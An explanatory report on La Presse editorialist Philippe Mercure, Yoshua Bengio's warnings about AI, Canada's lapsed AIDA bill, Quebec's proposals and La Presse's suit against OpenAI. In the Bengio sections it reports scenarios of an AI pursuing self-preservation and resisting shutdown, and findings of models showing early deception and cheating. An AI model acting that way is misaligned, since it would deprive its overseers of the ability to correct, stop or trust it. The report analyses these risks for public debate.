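# Philippe Mercure's La Presse editorials on AI regulation and Yoshua Bengio's warnings

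## Philippe Mercure and the editorial page of La Presse

Philippe Mercure is an editorial writer at La Presse, a French-language daily in Montreal, and a former science journalist. His background and location make artificial intelligence (AI) an obvious subject for him. Yoshua Bengio, who pioneered some of the methods behind systems such as ChatGPT, works in Montreal and has become one of the best-known people warning that AI could do catastrophic harm. Canada's federal Bill C-27, which would have regulated AI, never became law. An editorial writer covering AI has to decide how much weight the warnings deserve and what governments should do about them.

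Mercure's own arguments are hard to establish. Searches under his name turn up only one article on AI, from June 2018, more than four years before ChatGPT's release. They turn up no editorial on AI regulation or on Bengio, and no biography that gives the year he joined the editorial team or any prizes he has won.

### Mercure's texts on AI

The list of his AI texts that can be dated and titled has a single entry:

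- 17 June 2018, Mercure's *L'intelligence artificielle au service de la justice* (2018) ("Artificial intelligence in the service of justice"), in La Presse+, the newspaper's tablet edition. Probably a news report.

The entry comes from a catalogue of press articles kept by the Cyberjustice Laboratory, a research group at the Université de Montréal that studies technology in the courts. The laboratory lists Mercure's article under one of its own projects. The entry gives two dates, 17 June in the citation and 18 June beside it. It has no summary. The title suggests that the article is about uses of AI in the legal system, but it doesn't show what Mercure reported, whom he interviewed or whether he raised any doubts. The catalogue doesn't label the article an editorial or a column, so calling it a report is a guess based on the title and on Mercure's work as a science journalist.

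One entry very likely understates how much Mercure has written about AI. A science journalist in Montreal had plenty of occasions to write about it in the late 2010s, and an editorial writer had more after ChatGPT. The laboratory would have had little reason to catalogue an editorial about AI risk in general. The gap could easily come from what search engines index, so it is poor evidence that Mercure kept silent on the subject and no evidence of whether he agrees with Bengio.

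### The newspaper and its editorials

La Presse dates from 1884. It ended its weekday print edition in 2016 and its Saturday print edition at the end of 2017, and it now publishes only online. A non-profit trust owns it. Access is free, and donations cover part of its costs. La Presse (2025) reported more than 100,000 donors since 2019 and four million monthly readers. It also describes its newsroom as the largest independent French-language one in North America.

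An editorial is an opinion article from a newspaper's editorial team, unlike a news report, a personal column or a reader's letter. At some newspapers, the writer of a signed editorial sets out a position the paper has adopted, while at others the writer alone is responsible for the argument. If La Presse follows the first practice, an editorial signed by Mercure might express a collective position that he would not have chosen himself. Only La Presse's own policy could settle which practice applies. Until it does, it is safer to credit a signed editorial to its author and leave open whether it also represents the paper's position.

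La Presse separates news from opinion, but its journalists can move between the two during their careers. François Cardinal, who runs the newsroom as deputy publisher and vice-president for information, was once the paper's chief editorial writer, according to *François Cardinal*, a short biography from the Barreau du Québec, the province's bar association. Mercure moved in the opposite direction, from science reporting to editorials.

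### AI as local news in Montreal

Bengio is a professor at the Université de Montréal. According to the Canada School of Public Service's *Reflections by Yoshua Bengio* (2025), he founded Mila, the Quebec AI research institute in Montreal, and serves as its scientific advisor. For a Montreal newspaper, one of the main figures in a worldwide argument about AI is therefore a local academic, and decisions about AI funding or rules affect a local employer.

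*Entraîner l'actualité*, a study by Dandurand, Blottière and colleagues, examines how Canadian newspapers covered AI from 2012 to 2021, before ChatGPT was released. The Institut national de la recherche scientifique (INRS), a Quebec research university, published it in 2023. The study is part of Shaping AI, a project with teams in Canada, France, Germany and the United Kingdom. The researchers interviewed 14 French- and English-speaking journalists about how they choose and frame AI stories. They also analysed newspaper articles in both languages by computer, using two methods. Topic modelling groups articles by the words that tend to occur together, to show roughly what the coverage was about. Named-entity recognition identifies the people and organisations in each article so that researchers can count them.

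Bengio was more prominent in the French papers, while Geoffrey Hinton, a deep-learning pioneer associated with the Vector Institute, appeared more often in the English ones. (Deep learning, the method behind ChatGPT, trains artificial neural networks with many layers.) Otherwise the researchers found no significant difference between the two languages. Counting names is limited evidence, since an article can mention Bengio without relying on his judgement. The choice of expert still matters on Dandurand and colleagues' view of journalism. They argue that neither reporters nor the specialists they interview are neutral observers, because both describe AI from their own loyalties, expectations and expertise, and that a newspaper that keeps returning to the same specialists gives them legitimacy as well as visibility.

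The business pages carried nearly 45% of the French-language coverage. Across the whole collection, the largest group of articles (2,526) dealt with business, the economy and the funding of AI. The next largest (2,010) covered potential applications in areas such as health care, transport, farming and banking. Journalists gave more attention to gadgets and self-driving cars than to the technical or social complications of AI because they looked for stories that would appeal to readers, and those tended to concern daily life. One journalist interviewed described a general acceptance that AI research and deployment would inevitably continue.

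There were exceptions from 2017 on, when newspapers covered several public disputes about AI, including the Sidewalk Labs project in Toronto, the sale of the Montreal company Element AI, and the facial-recognition firm Clearview AI. These disputes gave critics a chance to be heard but were often short-lived. The researchers write that praise for a supposed fourth industrial revolution resumed soon after the Clearview scandals.

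Mercure's 2018 article falls inside this period. If its title is a fair guide, it belongs with the stories about applications, which would make it typical of its time. The study doesn't cover anything he wrote later, because it stops in 2021, before ChatGPT. It shows Bengio as a scientist whom French-language reporters consulted during a boom, but not whether the same papers gave him as much space or credence once he was warning about the technology.

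### The lawsuit against OpenAI

La Presse also has a stake in how the law treats AI. On 24 November 2025, it announced that it had sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in Québec Superior Court. It alleges that OpenAI trained its AI model on thousands of La Presse articles without consent or payment, and it wants OpenAI to acknowledge this and compensate the newspaper. Patrick Bourbeau, the newspaper's vice-president for legal affairs, said that La Presse was acting "without waiting for a legislative framework".

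Bourbeau gave a fuller account of the lawsuit in an interview, Isarta's *Their Business Model is Based on the Systematic Plundering of Protected Content* (2025). La Presse filed when it did because Quebec allows three years to bring such a claim. OpenAI had released ChatGPT to the public on 30 November 2022, so less than a week remained. A group of other Canadian news organisations had sued OpenAI in Ontario a year earlier, but La Presse could not safely join them because its website's terms of use require any lawsuit to take place in Quebec. It sued only OpenAI because it could not afford to sue several companies at once.

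Bourbeau says La Presse tested ChatGPT from its launch and received answers that drew on La Presse articles. An informal study, which La Presse obtained through an American law firm, suggested the same. La Presse's server logs show thousands of visits from OpenAI's automated programs. Bourbeau says the visits continued after La Presse posted the standard notice telling such programs to stay away, and after it put up a technical barrier in September 2025. He adds that anyone can ask ChatGPT for the day's five main stories on the La Presse website and get them.

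These points do not all support the same claim. The announced lawsuit is about training, but a chatbot that can list today's headlines is fetching them today, which is different from having learned from old articles. The early tests bear on training more directly, and the logs could fit either use. All of this is also one side's account. Bourbeau expects OpenAI to offer a defence similar to American "fair use", which allows some copying without permission, but he argues that the Canadian version of the rule is much narrower.

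La Presse is not seeking a licensing agreement like those some foreign publishers have signed. Bourbeau said it wants to keep a direct relationship with its readers, and he compared such deals to the way some media became dependent on Facebook and Google twenty years ago. He said the company has no objection to AI platforms that operate legally and pay for what they use, and that it intends to develop AI tools for its own readers.

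The Quebec case is not known to have moved past the filing, and Bourbeau expected a long fight. The Ontario case is further along. In November 2026 the Ontario Court of Appeal dismissed OpenAI's argument that the dispute belonged in an American court. The Canadian Press, one of the plaintiffs, reported the ruling in *Court allows news publishers' copyright lawsuit against OpenAI to go ahead* (2026). The ruling allows the publishers to sue in Ontario but does not decide whether OpenAI infringed anyone's copyright. It does not bind a court in Quebec, though La Presse's lawyers could cite it if OpenAI raises the same objection there.

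La Presse stands to gain money from the lawsuit if the courts take a strict view of what AI companies owe publishers. This financial interest is relevant to any editorial it has run since November 2025 in favour of tighter copyright rules for AI. The interest is much weaker on catastrophic risk, because the newspaper's claim for compensation does not depend on whether Bengio is right. Bourbeau speaks for the company's management, so his remarks are not evidence of what Mercure thinks.

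## Yoshua Bengio's warnings and the arrival of ChatGPT

None of Mercure's writing on Bengio or generative AI is available, so his view of the warnings is unknown. Bengio has explained his warnings many times since March 2023, and academics in Quebec have disagreed with him in print.

### ChatGPT reaches Quebec

In 2012 Bengio said that a mouse's brain was infinitely more intelligent than any algorithm, and suggested asking him again in ten years. OpenAI released ChatGPT ten years later. University Affairs' *‘We haven’t yet had an AI Hiroshima’* (2024), a profile published after Bengio had changed his mind, reports the remark.

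Generative AI, systems that produce text, images, sound or code on request, existed before ChatGPT. Anctil (2023), in *L’éducation supérieure à l’ère de l’IA générative*, attributed the sudden public interest to ChatGPT, which anyone could use for free. Technology companies then raced to improve such systems and build them into browsers, search engines and office software.

Teachers reacted quickly. The Université du Québec en Outaouais (UQO) keeps a list of press articles on AI in education, including a 2022 report in the Montreal daily Le Devoir about a shock wave in teaching and another from 2023 about unease in the cégeps, Quebec's public colleges. The only La Presse article on the list is M. Perrault's *ChatGPT fait peur aux chercheurs* ("ChatGPT frightens researchers"), and Mercure doesn't appear. Some critics thought plagiarism and unequal access were the smallest problems. Martin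 and Mussi, who both teach philosophy at college level, argued in *Il faut débrancher la machine pour lutter contre la colonisation du monde* ("We must unplug the machine to fight the colonisation of the world") that ChatGPT was speeding up the computerisation of education and of society as a whole.

### The pause letter

On 29 March 2023, Mila (2023) announced that Bengio, then its scientific director, had signed an open letter organised by the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit working on catastrophic risk. Patriquin (2023) reported in *Yoshua Bengio signs open letter calling for a six-month halt* that several hundred people from AI and the technology industry had also signed, including Elon Musk. They asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, but no major laboratory did. The pause would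 not have affected existing products such as ChatGPT.

Mila invited journalists to a question-and-answer session about the letter, so Montreal newsrooms had easy access to the letter's most prominent local signatory. On 12 April the Opposition officielle (2023), the largest opposition party in Quebec's National Assembly, called for a public discussion of AI across Quebec after its innovation critic met Mila's researchers. Two weeks later the Assembly's library published *ChatGPT, qu’es-tu?* ("ChatGPT, what are you?"), which includes an overview of AI in Quebec (Houle, 2023).

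Bengio's concerns that spring were mostly political. In May he told the Financial Times that rapid progress in AI endangered democracy and "the very nature of truth", and he called the race between big technology companies unhealthy, according to The Logic's *Yoshua Bengio urges governments to move fast on AI*. By September his emphasis had shifted, and he argued in *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (Bengio, 2023) that AI with superhuman abilities could emerge within a few years and that people had to act to protect their existence as well as their democracy and rights.

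### The argument step by step

Bengio gave a fuller version in Obvia, IVADO and Mila's *The Major Risks of Generative AI* (2024), a collection of written answers by speakers from a panel in Montreal on 14 August 2023. (Obvia and IVADO are Quebec research networks. Bengio was scientific director of IVADO as well as Mila, and the event was his idea.) Taken together with his later interviews, the argument runs roughly like this:

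1. AI capabilities are growing quickly and could reach human level within years or a couple of decades.
2. Nobody knows how to guarantee that a system more capable than people will keep to their aims.
3. Competition between companies and between countries discourages caution.
4. Governments should therefore act before anyone has proved the danger.

Bengio also uses the claim about capabilities to explain why he changed his mind. He writes that he and his fellow Turing Award winners, Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, used to think human-level AI was decades or even centuries away. They shortened their estimates because deep learning progressed, often in ways that surprised them. He adds that digital computers differ from brains in ways that might give an AI system large intellectual advantages once it reached human level. But he finds the "singularity", a runaway and unlimited growth of machine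 intelligence, rather implausible, because many problems are unsolvable with limited computing power. A system with an upper limit could still be better than people at enough things to be dangerous.

In 2024, Bengio said that no advanced AI system was demonstrably safe against loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop a system that acts against their wishes. This is a weaker claim than saying that any existing system was likely to escape. In his simplest bad scenario, someone gives a powerful AI the central goal of preserving itself, as some people already say they want to do. The system then has a reason to prevent anyone from switching it off. If it is more competent than people in the areas that matter, the outcome of the resulting conflict is uncertain.

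The later version of his warning doesn't depend on anyone making that mistake. On a World Economic Forum podcast, he said that AI systems have goals that their developers didn't put in and don't control, and that these goals go against instructions. He compared training an AI to raising a tiger cub, because it learns from experience and nobody knows how it will turn out. In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), an interview from early that year, he said that several concerns had been only theoretical until the past year, when some of the most advanced models showed early signs of deception, cheating and situational awareness (roughly, a model's grasp of its own circumstances, such as whether it is being tested). These findings make it harder to say that training reliably produces the intended behaviour. They don't show that people can no longer shut such a model down, since a model would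 need to be much more capable to prevent that.

Bengio grants that competition between AI companies can counterbalance the power of any one of them, although the cost of computing and the scarcity of talent already leave only a few in contention. But he also thinks competition makes everyone hurry, and he fears an arms race between countries in which a mistake leads to loss of control. Breaking up the largest AI companies might therefore reduce one of the dangers he worries about and increase another.

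Bengio used an analogy at a Montreal conference in September 2024 to support his call to act before there is proof. *AI development is like speeding in a car* (Lowey, 2024) reports that he compared AI development to driving fast on a winding mountain road in fog. He said there might be a precipice ahead and that the scientific evidence could not settle whether there was. He argued that a driver who cannot see should slow down, even if there turns out to be no cliff.

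This seems right, but it leaves open how much to slow down. Every precaution has drawbacks, and the same reasoning would justify some precaution against almost any imaginable disaster. How much precaution is justified depends on how likely the disaster is and whether a later correction would still be possible. In 2024, Bengio said there were "significant chances" of the risks far outweighing the benefits of innovation unless governments acted quickly, but he gave no specific probability. Someone who thinks the chance is one in a million can accept the analogy and still reject most of his programme.

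Bengio doesn't seem confident that governments will act in time. In the 2026 profile *Yoshua Bengio*, Hampson quotes him on the "Goldilocks accident" that worried computer scientists hope for, one large enough to wake people up but too small to do serious damage to infrastructure or institutions. He fears instead that the danger will grow gradually and that people will get used to it until it is too late.

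### What he asks governments to do

Bengio based his 2024 proposals on four things he thought governments could influence: who has access to powerful AI and under what oversight, how well a system's behaviour matches what people intend, how capable it is, and how much it can do in the world. He wanted governments to ban powerful systems unless their developers could show convincingly that the systems were safe. This would reverse the usual burden of proof, since regulators could stop a system without first proving it was dangerous.

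Alongside regulation, he asked for a large increase in public research on AI safety and for work on defences against both rogue AI and people who use AI to do harm. Secure laboratories in several places, overseen by several countries, would develop these defences, partly in secret. He compared the investment needed to that for the space programme and nuclear technology.

His most specific measures concerned cybersecurity. Developers would have to register very large language models with the government if the models could program above a certain threshold, and protect the models' code and settings from copying. They would also remove code used in cyberattacks from the training data. Non-profit organisations would audit the companies' systems and build alternatives for public purposes.

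Hugo Loiseau, a political scientist at the Université de Sherbrooke who was on the same panel, gave a reason to doubt the international part of Bengio's plan. He said states want supremacy in cyberspace, so efforts to stop the spread of cyberweapons hardly work. He expected the most powerful states to try to control other countries' AI while remaining free to build their own. He still recommended the nuclear non-proliferation regime as a model, though he called it far from perfect. Bengio's plan needs the leading countries to accept limits on themselves, but they are least likely to agree during an arms race, when the case for limits is strongest.

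By November 2025, Bengio's public requests were more modest in form. *Govt action on AI risks is humanity's most important project, Bengio says* (Hersey, 2025) reported that he wanted public money for research into AI risks, rules that make developers disclose how they manage those risks, and incentives for companies to take them seriously. Bengio suggested the European Union's AI Act as a possible model.

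### His statements in 2026

In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) summarised the scientific evidence on general-purpose AI. Bengio chaired the work, and more than 100 specialists contributed. Twenty-nine countries, the United Nations, the OECD and the EU each nominated someone to its advisory panel, but the experts had full discretion over the content. The report carries more weight than an open letter as a summary of the evidence, though governments did not endorse Bengio's policies by nominating advisers. According to Transformer's summary, the report found that capabilities are accelerating, risks are growing, and methods of reducing those risks are failing to keep pace.

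His tone varied during the first half of the year. In January he said that his new research had made him more optimistic by "a big margin" (Goldman, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yoshua Bengio says he's found a fix*). In May he again warned of extinction, this time within ten years and caused by machines with their own "preservation goals" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines*). The two positions are compatible, because he can be optimistic about the technical problem and still be pessimistic about competition. Hampson describes the research as a blueprint for an AI system that would not harm people, but it reduces the danger only if somebody builds the system and the companies ahead in the race adopt it or something like it.

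BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio warns of “catastrophic risks” of agentic AI* reports a speech in which Bengio said that the length of the tasks AI models can complete was doubling every seven months, and that AI would reach human level at programming in five years. (Agentic AI acts on its own over many steps instead of only answering questions.) The seven-month figure matches a measurement published in March 2025 by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, when the best models succeeded half the time on tasks of about an hour. At that rate, they would reach tasks of about 380 hours, more than two months of full-time work, in five years.

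METR also noted that progress in 2024 had been faster than the long-run trend, so five years may be too long an estimate. Programming is only one skill, and a correct forecast about it wouldn't establish that AI will escape control. But this forecast is hard to dismiss as exaggeration because it stays so close to a published measurement.

### The objection about present harms

Bengio's critics on the Montreal panel mostly wanted strict regulation too. They disagreed with him about what it should be for.

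Caroline Lequesne, a legal scholar who works in France, made the objection most directly. She warned against sacrificing the present "in the name of a hypothetical future". AI already helps people manipulate public opinion and make pornographic deepfakes, and its first victims are often economically and socially vulnerable. If politicians neglect them, she argued, the companies and public bodies that deploy these systems will conclude that they can do as they like. She called the darkest scenarios possible, even probable, but objected to giving them all of the available political energy.

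Sonja Solomun, of McGill University's Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, focused on the power of a handful of firms whose decisions about AI affect billions of people who have little say in them. She wanted outright bans on some uses, such as surveillance that people must accept to get housing or education. She also argued that reducing harm is too narrow a goal for regulators, because it ignores whether a particular use of AI is justified in the first place. Contributors to the left-wing Quebec journal Nouveaux Cahiers du socialisme took the criticism of corporate power further in an issue with articles on surveillance capitalism, teachers' unions and the public service. One of them, Jonathan Durand Folco, proposed shared ownership and a "degrowth" communism as an alternative.

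Jocelyn Maclure, a McGill philosopher who chaired Quebec's commission on ethics in science and technology until February 2024, saw no reason in recent progress to consider an uncontrollable superintelligence imminent, or even likely. Maclure also saw no good reason to believe that machines "with no will of their own" would try to dominate humanity. The risks that Maclure thought called for binding rules were illegal discrimination, breaches of privacy and disinformation. Maclure acknowledged that the position needed an argument, but did not give one in that short answer.

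Bengio did not answer any of them directly, since the collection prints the speakers' responses side by side, but he partly addressed their criticisms in his own contribution. He asked for rules covering all current and anticipated harms, with closer scrutiny for the more severe ones. His three main categories of risk were malicious use, excessive concentration of power, and loss of control. Concentration of power was therefore among his main concerns, and he included human rights violations that people had already documented. He also said that uncertainty increases along that list, so he agreed with his critics that loss of control was the least certain risk.

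This answers the charge that he ignores present harms or corporate power. His warnings might still distract other people from those problems, but none of the panellists offered evidence about where public attention or money had gone. The two concerns have reinforced each other at least once. In an April 2023 commentary, *A father of AI looks on from Montreal, sick with worry*, Patriquin used Bengio's alarm to argue that the forces behind Google and Facebook already had a grip on AI.

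Maclure's objection is more fundamental, but the pace of progress since 2024 has made part of it much harder to defend, namely the argument from the state of the technology that highly capable systems are far off. The point about will holds up better, but it may not answer Bengio's scenario. The self-preserving AI in that scenario needs no desires or consciousness, only a goal and enough skill to pursue it when people try to intervene. To rebut this, Maclure would have to show that systems without a will cannot pursue goals in the relevant sense, or that people would always be able to stop them.

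Lequesne's worry about political energy still applies even if Bengio is right about everything else. Audits, registration and independent oversight could serve both agendas, but secure laboratories on the scale of a space programme would do little for someone denied a job by a biased system. A new regulator with a small staff would still have to decide whether to start by testing the most powerful models for loss of control or checking hiring software for discrimination.

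## AI legislation in Ottawa and Quebec City, and international agreements

A federal bill on AI had been before Parliament for nine months when Bengio signed the pause letter in March 2023. No editorial by Mercure on that bill is known, and the only AI article found under his name appeared four years before the government introduced it. Others at La Presse wrote about AI. *IA : Nous sommes à la croisée des chemins* ("AI: we are at a crossroads"; Desroches and Yelle, 2025) mentions an article of 19 May 2025 by Alexandre Sirois.

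### How AIDA would have worked

François-Philippe Champagne, then the federal innovation minister, introduced Bill C-27 on 16 June 2022. *Mémoire sur le projet de loi C-27* (2023), a civil liberties brief to the Commons industry committee from the Coalition pour la surveillance internationale des libertés civiles, names the three acts in the bill. One covered consumer privacy, another set up a tribunal for privacy cases, and the third was the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA).

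AIDA's main obligations applied to high-impact systems. In the original bill, a high-impact system was simply one that met criteria the government would set later by regulation. In the autumn of 2023 Champagne proposed amendments that named seven classes instead:

- decisions about employment, including hiring, pay and dismissal
- decisions about who gets a service, and at what price
- the processing of biometric information, such as faces
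- the moderation and ranking of content online
- health care and emergency services
- decisions by courts and tribunals
- policing

The amendments also added separate duties for general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released five months after the bill's introduction.

AIDA sorts AI systems by risk, a method that did not originate in Canada. *Transformation de la réglementation à l’ère de l’IA* (2023), from the Canadian research organisation CIFAR, groups AIDA with the European Union's AI Act and traces the method to product safety, where regulators look for possible harms and try to reduce them. The method works less well for a chatbot than for a product with one known use, since the same chatbot can both write cover letters and screen them.

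Anyone who designed, developed or offered a high-impact system, or managed its operation, had to identify the risks of harm and of "biased output", take measures to reduce them, and check that the measures worked. Biased output meant, roughly, a result that unjustifiably disadvantaged someone on a ground that Canadian human rights law prohibits, such as race, sex or age. The same people also had to keep records, publish a plain-language description of the system, and notify the minister if its use caused serious harm or probably would.

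The innovation minister would have enforced these rules with help from an AI and Data Commissioner chosen from officials in the minister's own department. The minister could have demanded records, ordered an audit, and ordered a company to stop using a system that posed a serious risk of imminent harm. A company that broke its main duties could have been fined up to C$10 million or 3% of its worldwide revenue, whichever was greater. If a company knowingly or recklessly offered a system likely to cause serious harm, and the system then caused such harm, the maximum fine would have been C$25 million or 5%. Individuals could have gone to prison for the same offence.

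AIDA would have let companies assess the risks of their own systems and release them without prior approval, and the minister could have intervened afterwards. Bengio wanted the most powerful systems to need approval before release.

### Too little in the bill, or too little time

Critics objected that AIDA left too much to later regulations. Under the original text, members of Parliament would have approved multimillion-dollar fines without knowing which systems the fines would apply to. Neither companies nor the people who wanted protection from them could tell which companies were covered. The 2023 amendments partly addressed this by naming seven classes of systems, but regulations would still have determined much of what a company had to do about the risks it found.

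There is a reasonable case for leaving technical standards to regulations, which are easier to change than statutes. A law that had fixed every detail in June 2022 would have been out of date by the end of the year. The case is less convincing for the definition of a high-impact system, which determined the reach of the whole act and which Champagne was able to put in writing the following year.

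Supporters of the bill replied that delay was the bigger danger. The title of an article by Jennifer Quaid, a vice-dean at the University of Ottawa, claims that waiting to regulate AI is riskier than acting too fast. The article appeared in the Canadian magazine Policy Options, as part of a series that the magazine's publisher, the IRPP, ran in September 2023. Another article in the series, by Jocelyn Maclure and Alexis Morin-Martel, has a title meaning "the ethics of artificial intelligence is waiting for the law". Maclure is the McGill philosopher who thought an uncontrollable superintelligence unlikely, so some people who did not share Bengio's fears were also impatient for binding rules.

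In a November 2023 brief, the advocacy group Artificial Intelligence Governance and Safety Canada recommended a deep rewrite of AIDA. If there had been time, the group would have separated AIDA from the rest of the bill and reintroduced it after long consultations. But AI was advancing too quickly and people were already being harmed, so it asked the committee to keep the bill and fix it.

A year earlier, Bloc Québécois MP Sébastien Lemire had given a commercial reason to act quickly. In a debate on 28 November 2022, he said that Europe was threatening to withdraw its confidence in Canadian AI systems, particularly in banking (openparliament.ca, 2022).

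The government expected to need about two years after the bill's adoption to write the first regulations, so even a quick vote would not have produced working rules quickly. This somewhat weakened the case for speed, but the two years could not begin until Parliament passed a bill.

The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) never became law. The bill passed second reading, the vote on its general principle, on 24 April 2023, as Gazendam noted in The Hill Times, a political newspaper in Ottawa. The industry committee was still studying it when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau had Parliament prorogued on 6 January 2025. Prorogation ends a parliamentary session and any government bills that have not passed, so AIDA died without being voted down. Its critics had wanted a better law and its supporters a fast one, and neither group got what it wanted.

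### What Ottawa has done since

On 16 April 2025, hours before a federal election debate, the CSQ (2025), a Quebec union federation, asked the party leaders to commit to a framework law on AI. Its president, Éric Gingras, pointed out that billions in public money were going into the industry. The request would have revived the quarrel over AIDA, because a framework law (in French, *loi-cadre*) sets general principles and duties and leaves the details to later regulations.

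The new prime minister, Mark Carney, appointed Evan Solomon as Canada's first minister of AI in May 2025. Solomon soon said the government would put less emphasis on warnings and regulation and more on the economic benefits of AI. Ottawa consulted the public on a national strategy that October, and the research network Obvia responded with *Consultation gouvernementale sur les priorités nationales en matière d’intelligence artificielle* (Saba and Langlois, 2025).

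Parliament meanwhile studied AI again. The Commons ethics committee opened an inquiry into the challenges of AI and its regulation under a motion of 17 September 2025 and was still hearing witnesses on 26 January 2026, according to the official transcript, the Chambre des communes' *Témoignages* (2026). A committee of the Sénat du Canada has published an interim report on AI with recommendations.

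Antoine Guilmain, a lawyer who helps lead the cybersecurity and data protection group at Gowling WLG, testified before the ethics committee in November 2025. According to the House of Commons transcript, he warned against hasty AI laws and reminded members that Quebec already regulates automated decisions. Guilmain advises clients on complying with such laws, though openparliament.ca reports that he told the committee he spoke for neither his firm nor its clients. The committee heard him alongside Malo Bourgon, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that has long warned of human extinction from AI. Canada had still not passed an AI law more than three years after Bill C-27 was introduced, so "hasty" is an odd description of its record, but Guilmain's warning is easier to accept as advice on drafting the next bill.

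*Trouver le juste équilibre* ("Finding the right balance"), a guide by the Canadian law firm Osler that cites the international safety report of February 2026, states that Canada has no comprehensive framework for regulating AI. In June 2026 the federal government introduced Bill C-36, the Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act, and presented it as a cornerstone of its national strategy, "AI for All". C-36 covers the same subject as the privacy part of Bill C-27. AIDA, the AI part of C-27, has no known successor, and C-36 is not known to have passed.

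The CCLA, a national civil liberties association, argued that many of the bill's advertised benefits, including a right to have data deleted and a ban on surveillance pricing (using people's personal data to set the price they pay), restate protections that federal law has contained for more than 25 years. It also objected to the bill's broad exceptions for business activities and found no effective protection against AI systems. Better privacy law limits what companies can feed into an AI system but does much less about what the system then does, which was AIDA's subject.

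By September 2026 the tone in Ottawa may have changed slightly. A photograph in Van Dyk's *Un des pionniers de l’IA dit qu’il est temps de «se réveiller»* (2026) shows Bengio speaking at a press conference in Montreal on 16 September beside Solomon and Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger. That month Solomon also maintained that solutions to AI's dangers exist, according to the headline of L’Écho de Laval's *Des solutions existent pour les dangers posés par l’IA*. The joint appearance did not commit the government to any action, and no bill is known to have followed from it that autumn.

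### Quebec's proposed framework law

Mercure has no known text on Quebec's AI rules either. On 27 April 2023, weeks after the pause letter, the Quebec government asked the Conseil de l'innovation du Québec, a public advisory body, to organise a collective discussion of how to regulate AI. *Encadrement de l'intelligence artificielle (IA)* (2023), the announcement from the Cabinet du ministre de l'Économie, de l'Innovation et de l'Énergie, presents the request as the result of a non-partisan meeting between AI experts and politicians two weeks earlier.

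The Conseil brought together nearly 250 experts, collected more than 420 answers to a public questionnaire and held a forum for about 1,500 people. It released its report, *Prêt pour l'IA* ("Ready for AI"), on 5 February 2024, according to Obvia (2024), which took part in the work. The report contains 12 priority recommendations and 25 others (Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy, 2024).

The first recommendation was a framework law covering both companies and public bodies. Its rules would depend on the severity of a system's risks, and it would protect people from systems with a high risk of affecting their rights. Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy give the example of a general principle of transparency, which could become a specific right to be told when one is dealing with an AI system instead of a person. They begin their summary with Bengio and the pause letter, but the harms they expect from leaving AI unregulated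 are disinformation, discrimination and surveillance. The law they describe is closer to what Bengio's critics on the Montreal panel wanted than to his plan for the most powerful models, although the report treats generative AI and very capable systems as a special case.

The second recommendation was to create an authority, independent of the government, to enforce the law and draft its regulations. Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy suggest Quebec's financial regulator and its regulator of professions as models, and want the authority to run a permanent forum that includes citizens' groups. *Le cadre de gouvernance de l’intelligence artificielle* (2024), a file of documents from the Conseil de l’innovation du Québec's working group on governance, has more detail on the law and on generative AI.

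The main complaint against AIDA applies to this proposal too, since a framework law leaves the details for later. The independent authority would partly address it, because it would draft the rules in public, whereas under AIDA the government that wanted the AI industry to grow would also have written and enforced them. Obvia cautioned that Quebec would have to take account of standards adopted elsewhere to remain attractive and competitive. In February 2024, Quebec also risked duplicating a federal law, but that risk ended when Bill C-27 died.

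No known framework law followed. In 2024 the ministry responsible for digital affairs issued ten principles for the responsible use of AI by public bodies, which do not cover private companies. On 24 August 2026, with a provincial election approaching, La Presse reported that four Quebec parties had agreed to follow a code of conduct on AI. The headline appears in White (2026), in *De l’apogée des médias traditionnels aux influenceurs*, a media newsletter.

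Quebec has one binding rule that deals with AI directly, though it is part of privacy law and never uses the term. Since September 2023, an enterprise that uses personal information to make a decision "based exclusively on automated processing" has had to tell the person concerned that it did so, no later than when it announces the decision. If the person asks, it must also disclose which information it used and the main reasons and factors behind the decision. It must correct wrong information at the person's request and let them make observations to an employee who can review the decision. Public bodies have similar duties. The province's privacy regulator can impose penalties on companies of up to C$10 million or 2% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

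The duty covers only decisions made "exclusively" by computer, so it doesn't apply when a person makes the final decision, even if that person relies heavily on a computer's advice. The rule gives people an explanation and a hearing, but no right to a different decision.

### Whether Ottawa or the provinces may regulate AI

The Canadian constitution does not mention AI. It gives Ottawa power over criminal law and over trade and commerce, which in practice means cross-border trade and matters affecting the whole economy. The provinces have power over "property and civil rights", which includes most contracts, employment and consumer protection. Benoît Pelletier, a constitutional scholar and former Quebec minister, asked in the title of his article in the Policy Options series whether Ottawa or the provinces have jurisdiction over AI.

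Ottawa drafted AIDA to fit within federal jurisdiction. The bill's main duties covered activities in international or interprovincial trade, and it made the worst conduct a crime. There is also a practical argument for federal power, because people in every province use the same models, and ten sets of rules would be expensive to follow and easy for companies to play off against each other.

The argument for provincial control is that AI is a tool, not a subject of its own. Ottawa does not regulate most hiring, most private contracts or the running of hospitals, and on this view it should not gain control of them because they start using AI. Each side can cite a Supreme Court decision. In 2011 the court rejected a planned federal securities law because it reached too far into the daily regulation of an industry under provincial jurisdiction. In 2020, by five votes to four, it upheld a federal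 ban on forcing people to take genetic tests, over Quebec's objections, as a valid use of the criminal law power.

AIDA's criminal offences would probably have been the safest part in a court challenge, and its detailed duties for employers and service providers the most vulnerable, but it lapsed before any court could consider it. The political conflict was milder than one might expect. Lemire, whose party wants Quebec to be independent, told the Commons that he had pressed Champagne on the primacy of Quebec's legislation, and he thanked the minister for listening, according to openparliament.ca. He was praising the bill as a whole. Its privacy part let Ottawa exempt organisations in provinces with similar laws, but AIDA had no matching exemption.

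### The Paris Call

No known text by Mercure discusses an AI summit or treaty. Canada's most recent international commitment is the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November 2026. France and several AI companies, including OpenAI, also signed it. The signatories promised to have AI systems tested externally where appropriate and to share alerts about serious incidents.

The Call sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk, so a signatory that has tested nothing after a year could say that testing was not yet appropriate. The promise on alerts is more useful, because a company that discovers a dangerous failure in its model often has information that its competitors and governments need.

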